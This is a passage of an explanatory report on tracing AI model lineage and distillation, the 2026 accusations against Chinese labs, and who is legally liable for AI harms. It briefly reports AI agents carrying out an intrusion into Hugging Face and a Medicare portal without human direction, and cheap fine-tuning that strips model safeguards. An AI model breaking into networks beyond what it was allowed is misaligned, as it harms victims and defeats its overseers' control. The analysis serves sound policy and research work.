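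Using more prompts doesn't prevent false matches between models that were merely trained on similar data. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 53% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. With 500 prompts, the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.17). With 3,000 prompts, the p-value falls to 0.01 and the test would count as finding a relationship, but similar training data could also produce a three-point gap. Nikolić and colleagues found this pattern on their benchmark of smaller models, where going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

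The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls on that benchmark, precision fell below 10%. A medical model will resemble another medical model more than it resembles a general chatbot, so an accuser who picks the wrong controls, by mistake or on purpose, can make almost any two specialised models look related. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

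*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that have several ancestors. It tests whether all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. If they aren't, it moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. On a benchmark of 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters, when 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names. The mathematical guarantee is against leaving out a true ancestor. It protects innocent developers less well, because unrelated models are rarely all equally close to the suspect, so the test can list one of them.

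In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether model B descends from model A by using the order in which A's developer presented the training data. A model predicts recent training examples slightly better than old ones. If B also predicts A's later examples better than A's earlier ones, B very probably descends from A, because A's developer shuffled the data at random and an independent model could match that order only by luck. The researchers do not compare the models' general behaviour because they found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant.

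The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models, which had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The three whose origins were hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had hidden the lineage by damaging the models. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a popular research model, which seems to have been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one listed (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

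However, the test requires A's training records, and developers keep such records secret, partly for fear of copyright suits. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the training order of a harmless portion of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, which would let an outsider repeat the test. Regulators could make that easier by requiring developers to deposit this ordered list before they release a model.

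### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give a secret response, such as ten particular random digits in answer to a meaningless phrase. An unrelated model would give that answer about once in ten billion attempts. Anyone who knows the phrase can check a suspected copy with a single question, but a thief who finds the phrase can remove the response with further training.

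To detect distillation, the hidden signal has to be in the model's ordinary answers. A watermark makes the teacher model slightly favour certain tokens, chosen with a secret key, and a student model trained on enough of its answers picks up the same preference. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose tokens by how detectable they will make the student, rather than relying on it to absorb a general bias. They report stronger detection than earlier methods on mathematics, dialogue and programming, with little loss of quality, even when they don't know the student's architecture.

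*Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to check for a watermark using only the suspect model's text. The tester calculates how training on the suspect model's answers would change a third, clean model, does the same for the teacher's watermarked answers, and measures how closely the two changes align. The tester then repeats the comparison with decoy keys. With 999 decoys, the real key would rank first for an unrelated model only once in 1,000 tests.

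Later training can weaken or remove watermarks. Fingerprints are also open to fraud, because a developer could find an unusual behavior in a rival's model and claim to have planted it. To guard against this, developers can deposit a hash of their secret fingerprint with a neutral body before releasing a model.

### Detecting distillation without a fingerprint

If the teacher's developer planted nothing, the student's own habits are the only evidence in the model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that it isn't enough to ask how predictable a student finds a teacher's answers, because some teachers write text that every model finds easy. They compare the student with an earlier version of itself:

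score = L(earlier version) − L(student)

where L is a model's average surprise at each token of the teacher's answers (the negative log of the probability it gave that token). A high score means that the student has become better at predicting this teacher in particular. The candidate teacher with the highest score is the main suspect.

The method picked the right teacher out of four almost every time for 19 small student models that the team had trained itself. It also picked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to be its students. A few dozen training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace, so a positive result is a poor measure of how much the student gained.

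Deciding whether distillation happened at all is harder than choosing between suspects. It requires a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the next, and the right threshold depends on the teacher. When the team set the threshold without using any students of the teacher in question, the method was right in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also needs the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its answer. Given only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it never picked the right teacher. American frontier developers hide this reasoning, so outsiders can't run the test reliably on the models that matter most.

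A developer could run the test itself, since it has its own model's reasoning. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, suggest that the auditor set the threshold by training some students on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. The auditor then checks which group the suspect resembles. In a preliminary study with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, this method detected every distilled student at a significance level of 2%.

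Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to disputed models. DeepSeek-R1 showed possible traces of OpenAI's o1, consistent with an earlier accusation by OpenAI. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study, but not every result favors the company. For OpenAI's own open-weight model, GPT-OSS, the top candidates for its teacher were DeepSeek-R1 and another Chinese model. The team had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, and all of these models may have learned from o1. The GPT-OSS case shows why the team calls its results preliminary, since a test can easily mistake one model for another's teacher when both learned from the same source.

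### The accusations of 2026

The public cases against Chinese developers depend mostly on evidence about accounts, not on tests of finished models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or 1%.

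In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused China of distillation campaigns, in a memo that ASIS International reported. On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes the extraction of billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Both Anthropic and the agencies say the laboratories used false accounts and resellers to get around regional restrictions.

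These accusations combine several claims: that a coordinated group ran the accounts, that its members worked for a particular laboratory, that the laboratory trained a model on the answers, and that the Chinese government knew.

#### The accounts and the people behind them

Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns who ran the accounts. It says the DeepSeek accounts had synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods, and that request metadata led to specific researchers at the laboratory. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic linked MiniMax to the activity through request metadata and infrastructure, and the timing matched the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

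Anthropic has "high confidence" in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it hasn't published the logs. Someone else could have registered accounts under a Moonshot researcher's name, but it is hard to see why anyone would pay for 3.4 million exchanges to frame Moonshot. The volume also makes it unlikely that a few employees were experimenting on their own.

Other companies have made similar reports from their own records. Just Security recounts that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google has documented attempts on its Gemini models. In late September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and tied a core group to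 people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. These companies all have commercial reasons to accuse Chinese rivals, but their logs are separate, so their claims about accounts are fairly credible when taken together.

The agencies' advisory adds less independent support than it might seem to. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* notes that the advisory describes how MiniMax switched to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours, an observation Anthropic had published in February. The agencies may well have secret evidence of their own, but a reader can't tell how much of the advisory repeats what the companies told the agencies.

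#### Use in training

Nobody outside the laboratories has seen them train on Claude's answers. Anthropic infers that they did from the requests, which asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and to grade answers, both useful for training. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was allegedly training. Training is by far the most likely explanation. A laboratory might collect some answers just to compare its own model with Claude, but it wouldn't need 13 million.

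How much the laboratories gained is much less clear. Klein, an Anthropic representative, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" but that the company couldn't quantify them precisely. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been useful. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 examples from a stronger model raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 38% to 51%, though a frontier model would probably improve less from each example.

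The agencies go further than Anthropic and list which American models each company used, but parts of the list don't make sense. They write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to download and build on.

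#### The case of Kimi K3

The most disputed claim is that Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable 5. Kratsios made it in July without giving evidence, and the agencies repeated it in September. In Dir.bg's *Разследване*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the AI researcher Braden Hancock objects that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only about two weeks after Fable became widely available on 1 July, too soon to generate enough data and train so strong a model on it. This is a persuasive argument against Kimi K3 being mainly a copy of Fable, but Moonshot could still have used some Fable data late in training, or far more data from older Claude models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

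In August, researchers from several European institutes and the security company Snyk tested Kimi K3. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that they obtained some of the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When they gave Kimi K3 the opening words of that reasoning, it sometimes continued with strikingly similar text. An American open-weight model and one from DeepSeek showed no such resemblance to Claude, which makes a coincidence less likely. But two comparison models are few, given how much Nikolić and colleagues' results depended on their controls. The researchers themselves wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for example, have learned the style from Claude's text on the public internet or from another model trained on Claude's outputs.

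#### What the Chinese government knew

Anthropic didn't claim in February that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns. The agencies judged in their advisory that it likely did, but they didn't explain the basis for that judgment. On the scale American intelligence agencies usually use, "likely" leaves a substantial chance that they are wrong. Chinese officials could hardly have missed the public accusations after February, so the claim is much more significant if it refers to what they knew in 2024 or 2025. Even then, international law treats knowing about a company's conduct differently from ordering it.

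#### The replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the September accusations as an attack on the progress of China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies didn't immediately comment, though Moonshot had earlier denied building its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Members of Congress are considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models (Shepard, 2026). Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

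Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The main complaint against the Chinese laboratories is that they broke the American companies' terms of use, and no court has ruled on it. The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported, and the agencies published theirs weeks before President Xi was due in Washington. All this is a good reason to let a neutral expert examine the logs before anyone imposes penalties, though it doesn't make the logs false.

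#### Linking the accounts to a model

Watermarked answers could supply the missing evidence of training. The agencies already advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers can do so without telling the distillers. A developer could use a different watermark for each suspected group of accounts and deposit the keys with a neutral body. If a laboratory's next model then showed one group's watermark, that would be strong evidence that it had trained on the answers given to that group.

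The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that officials were finding "watermarks" from American models in Chinese ones, according to Dir.bg. The Treasury didn't explain what these were. If they are real watermarks, the Treasury could give the keys to an independent laboratory, which could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 without the company's permission because the model's weights are public.

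## Which company or person the law holds responsible

Even if a watermark proved that Kimi K3 had learned from an American model, an authority would still need a defendant. Technical evidence leads to a machine, an account or a model, and none of these can pay a fine or obey an order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

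Naming the company may not be enough either, because "OpenAI" refers to a group of legal entities. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists Altman and five OpenAI entities as defendants. California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion names two of them, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus 100 defendants the state may identify later, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The $2,500 penalty per violation would apply to each defendant separately, so the total also depends on the number of defendants.

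### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU puts its duties on a model's provider. This is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even for free. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, company A is the provider if it releases a model it hired company B to develop, or if it uploads its own model to a website that company C runs. When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. For a decentralised training run like Covenant-72B, that would probably be Covenant AI and not the people who lent their chips.

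The definition depends on release, but the guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that a laboratory uses only to research its successor might still fall outside the definition, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before releasing a model. The representative checks and keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign and tell the office if it believes the provider is breaking the law. The Commission can fine only the provider, though, so officials can contact the representative but cannot seize its assets to pay a fine.

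A developer can also stay out of the EU market by clearly ruling out use of its model there. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider.

### When a modification creates a new provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator:

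compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The table shows what modifications of that size would cost, assuming as before that H100s rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their top speed.

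| Compute used to train the original | Modification that creates a new provider | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | $46,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | $93 million |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million |

A new provider usually has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications today are large enough to make the modifier a new provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

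Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. In 2023 researchers removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, using far less compute than any threshold in the table. The Commission defends a relative test on the grounds that training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. That is a good reason to scale the threshold, but a scaled threshold still misses dangerous modifications that take little compute.

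*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) suggests considering how far a modification changes the model's behaviour, or whether the modifier adapts the model for a high-risk use. Behaviour is closer to what regulators care about, but a modifier can calculate its compute before it starts and can measure behaviour only afterwards. The Commission could keep the one-third compute test and add a separate trigger for deliberately removing safeguards.

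If a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer remains the model's only provider. The Commission reasons that a provider can't foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones, so a company that publishes the weights of a very capable model should already be assessing what happens when someone removes the safeguards.

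### Developers under the California and New York laws

The definitions in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are almost identical. The New York text replaced the original RAISE Act, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model is released, so the laws can cover a model from its first day of training.

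A *large* frontier developer is one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, those it controls, and those under the same control. A group therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its training to a subsidiary that has no revenue of its own. Neither statute defines control, so lawyers could dispute whether an investor with 30% of the shares and half the board seats controls a developer.

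The parent's revenue counts towards the subsidiary's size, but neither statute makes the parent pay the subsidiary's penalty. The penalty clauses also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents but faces no penalty under either act for failing to do so. California's attorney general might still be able to sue under the state's general unfair competition law.

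New York's original act counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with the revenue test. A start-up that spends $138 million of its investors' money on a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have been large under the old test, but under the new one it isn't large until its revenue is high enough.

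The two laws are less clear about someone who fine-tunes another company's model. Both count the original training and any later fine-tuning towards the threshold for a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that threshold. If someone adds 10²⁴ operations to a model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶, the result is a frontier model, but that person used only 10²⁴. The more natural reading is that they are not a frontier developer. Otherwise, anyone who did a little fine-tuning on a large open-weight model would become one, which would conflict with the California legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

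New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners every two years and whenever ownership changes. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, and often there won't be any. American securities law already makes large shareholders of public companies disclose their stakes, so the higher threshold loses less information than it seems to. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a company that wants to hide an owner.

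California's suit against OpenAI didn't depend on these definitions because its two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, can apply to any business. An intrusion that injures nobody also usually falls outside SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

### Parent companies and owners

A company is normally responsible for its own debts, and its shareholders, whether individuals or parent companies, can lose only what they invested. A court can make an exception by "piercing the corporate veil", which means treating the company and its owner as one.

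American courts generally pierce the corporate veil, holding an owner liable for its company's obligations, when the two have no real separate existence and respecting the separation would produce fraud or injustice. Mixed bank accounts and a subsidiary with far too little capital are typical evidence. English courts are stricter. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), they have pierced the veil essentially only when someone uses a company to evade an existing obligation. Marlow's shell company, with $173 million passing through it and a lawyer as its only director, would be a good candidate for veil piercing in America, but a properly funded research subsidiary with its own managers would not.

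Investigators may do better by showing what the parent itself did. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent isn't liable for pollution at a subsidiary's factory just because it owns the subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the polluting operations. For AI, the question would be whose engineers chose the data and started the training run. If they were Marlow's, Marlow would be liable as an operator, and a court wouldn't need to pierce the corporate veil.

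EU competition law makes it easier to hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary. If the parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary, the Commission can presume that it controls the subsidiary's conduct and fine it unless it proves otherwise. The AI Act has no such presumption for model providers. Adding one would save the AI Office from having to work out who gave the orders inside a corporate group.

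#### The 50% affiliates rule

American export law tests ownership by percentage alone. The Commerce Department keeps an export blacklist called the Entity List, which in the past didn't affect a listed company's separate subsidiaries. Under the affiliates rule, a foreign company automatically faces the same restrictions if listed companies own at least half of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

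The 50% rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% of a customer are enough to trigger it, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. It also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of X, and X owns half of Y, the rule covers Y even though the listed company's economic share is only 25%. But a listed company with 49% of the shares and every seat on the board doesn't trigger it. Exporters can apply the rule without judging who controls a customer, but a listed company with a 50% stake can evade it by selling 1% to a friend.

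The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The bureau suspended it that November for a year, and on 5 November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links this to the trade truce with China. The rule is therefore not in force in December 2026, and whether a Chinese-owned subsidiary is treated like its parent depends largely on trade talks. The remote-access rule of November 2026, which is in force, looks at where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered instead of using an ownership percentage.

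### Making proof easier for victims

A victim who identifies the right company still has to prove the case with evidence that the company holds. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes two EU directives as responses to this disadvantage. The EU adopted only one of them.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, including software and AI. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Several provisions make this easier:

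- Once the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
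- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. How much the last one helps victims depends on the country. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so requiring victims to show only that something is "likely" helps them very little. German judges must normally be fully convinced, so German victims gain much more.

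Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for harms such as death, injury and damage to private property or data, so Hugging Face could not have used it. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier for both companies and individuals through disclosure duties for high-risk AI systems and a presumption that a defendant's breach of duty caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by an AI agent must therefore prove fault under ordinary national law.

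Regulation also uses presumptions. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. In California, if an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

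### Strict, joint and personal liability

Most claims outside product liability depend on negligence, so the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. OpenAI has said that agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion without human direction. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's argument fits the usual legal test better. Blycha and colleagues point out that the defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened, so the defendant can't use an agent's unpredictability as a defence when it is part of the risk.

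Strict liability would make that dispute irrelevant, because the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. This gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would not think to require, but it also makes them pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage the use of agents unless companies can manage and insure the risk. Tran looks at nuclear power, where treaties place all liability on the plant's operator, who must carry insurance. Victims then know whom to sue, but suppliers of faulty parts face less legal risk.

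Joint liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. If one party cannot pay its share, the other parties, rather than the victim, bear the shortfall. Suppose a court assesses €10 million of harm and assigns 60% of the responsibility to a company that fine-tuned a model, 30% to its customer and 10% to the model's original developer. The fine-tuner has only €1 million, and the customer has €3 million. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets €5 million. Under joint liability the victim gets the full €10 million, but the original developer pays €6 million, six times its share.

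#### Duties on named officers

Personal duties affect managers who might treat a corporate fine as a business expense. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models must say who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An investigator can use the allocation to identify whom to interview, but it doesn't make anyone personally liable.

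British law requires banks to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. American law sometimes punishes corporate officers without proof of intent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't done so.

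Shareholders can also sue the directors of American companies. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let such a case proceed against the board of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI laboratory's board that never discussed loss of control would be in a similar position. Any damages go to the company, though, not to the people who were hurt.

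SB 53 may make it harder for a large developer's officers and directors to claim they didn't know about a catastrophic risk. The developer must share anonymous internal warnings about such risks with them at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom a warning accuses. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses both Altman and the company of ignoring safety warnings. In a case like this, prosecutors might use a dated report to the board as good evidence of what an officer knew.

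Personal liability also has a drawback, because a safety officer who could go to prison may write less down or hire a lawyer before speaking to an inspector. Personal liability works best when the duty is specific, such as certifying that an evaluation took place, and the officer has the power to carry it out.

### One case under all the rules

Suppose Marlow is a Californian company with $800 million in revenue and no frontier model of its own. Its subsidiary, Marlow Ireland, downloads an open-weight model that a developer outside the EU trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Marlow Ireland adapts the model for managing computer networks, using about 4 × 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 H100s rented for 116 days. This fine-tuning also removes much of the model's caution about risky commands. Marlow Ireland then sells the product under its own name.

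A German IT contractor buys the AI system and gives it full control of a clinic's network. The system deletes medication records, a patient receives the wrong dose and suffers €500,000 of harm, and the clinic loses €2 million in income.

| Rule | Who answers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as provider of the model | The original developer, and possibly Marlow Ireland | The modification is only 2% of the original compute but exceeds the fallback threshold |
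| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The original developer, if the state has jurisdiction | Marlow Ireland did not itself use 10²⁶ operations |
| Product Liability Directive | Marlow Ireland, to the patient | It made the defective product |
| Negligence | The contractor and probably Marlow Ireland | Neither took reasonable care |
| Parent liability | Marlow, only if it directed the work or a court pierces the veil | Ownership alone is not enough |
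| 50% affiliates rule | Nobody | No listed company owns Marlow Ireland, and the rule is suspended |

Under the AI Act, the result for Marlow Ireland depends partly on whether it knows how much compute the original developer used for training. If the developer published this figure, Marlow Ireland is far below the one-third threshold of 6.7 × 10²⁵. If Marlow Ireland can't find or estimate the figure, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴, and it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would also become the provider, however little compute it used, if the original developer had clearly excluded the model from the EU market.

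The state laws don't help the patient. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 doesn't impose downstream liability on developers. New York's act creates no right for victims to sue and expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. If a court adopted the broader reading of "frontier developer", Marlow Ireland would count as a large one because of its parent's $800 million, but it would owe any penalty to the state.

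The patient has the best claim. A court can order Marlow Ireland to disclose its fine-tuning records and presume a defect if the company refuses. The original developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it has a good defence because the fine-tuning removed the model's caution. The clinic can't use the directive and would have to sue the contractor for breach of contract or prove negligence. The compute provider isn't liable to anyone here because it rented out chips for a lawful purpose.

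Marlow has most of the money and is the hardest to hold liable. If emails show that its engineers in California decided to weaken the safeguards, it would be liable for its own conduct. Without such emails, the clinic may win a judgment only against a contractor and a subsidiary that can't pay €2 million.

### Regulating the company or the model

Much of the danger comes from how a company works. OpenAI's intrusion involved an unreleased model, reduced safeguards and a test environment that failed. An inspector who examined only finished models would have missed all of this. Duties on the company also continue when it replaces a model, and they don't depend on a compute threshold that a company can stay below by training more efficiently.

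Regulating companies works less well when the company is new, splits itself up or barely exists. An open-weight model can remain available after its developer is gone, and its danger doesn't depend on the developer's revenue. A rule that applies to the model covers whoever trains or modifies it, including a laboratory with no sales, but it can't control copies that are already public.

California and New York combine the two approaches by using a model's compute to identify the company and then regulating the company's practices. This is sensible, but revenue is a weak test of which companies matter most. A developer should count as large if either its revenue or its spending on training exceeds a set threshold. This would restore the spending threshold that New York removed.

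Critics object that broad definitions burden small developers and people who publish their work. The one-third test partly supports this objection, because someone who spends $46,000 modifying a small model can become a provider, while someone who spends $90 million modifying a very large one may not. But the duties for the small model are modest, and releasing it as open source removes most of the paperwork. New York's act does not cover universities doing academic research.

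The EU's open-source exemption is narrower than many publishers might expect. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires special permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. Models with systemic risk never qualify. Teichmann says open models are treated more lightly because their developers lose control of them after release. That is a fair reason for a small model, but the developer of a very capable one has complete control over whether to publish its weights, and can't undo the decision afterwards.

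Liability for other people's modifications is a better reason for concern. In the €10 million example, joint liability made the original developer pay €6 million although it was only 10% responsible, and a developer facing that risk might stop publishing its models. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software released outside commercial activity, which protects hobbyists and most academics. The exemption probably doesn't cover a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services.

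Small developers don't need an exemption from reporting dangerous incidents, because reporting costs very little. Every frontier developer in California already has that duty, and New York's law will impose it from 1 January 2027. A company that can spend $138 million on a training run can afford a penalty for failing to report.

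## When a company's conduct counts as a state's

A patient who receives the wrong dose can sue a company, but a country that suffers harm often wants an answer from another government, which may be the only authority able to make the developer stop. If Australia had asked the US government to answer for OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal, the US government could have replied that OpenAI is a private company. Under international law, that reply is usually sufficient.

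The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, treats several of the most important of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A company's conduct isn't attributable to a state just because the company has its headquarters or trains its models there.

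Without that rule, governments would be responsible for the conduct of millions of people they don't direct. But the rule also lets the state with the most power over a developer deny responsibility for what the developer does.

### The exceptions

Four of the Articles matter most for AI companies.

| Article | What counts as the state's conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces | A military unit attacks a network with an AI agent |
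| 5 | Acts of a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company uses AI to decide visa applications |
| 8 | Private acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An intelligence agency tells a developer to break into a foreign network |
| 11 | Private acts that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government takes over a developer's attack as official policy |

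Malik and colleagues argue that Article 4 is the right starting point when a military cyber command uses an autonomous system. The command is part of the state, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders.

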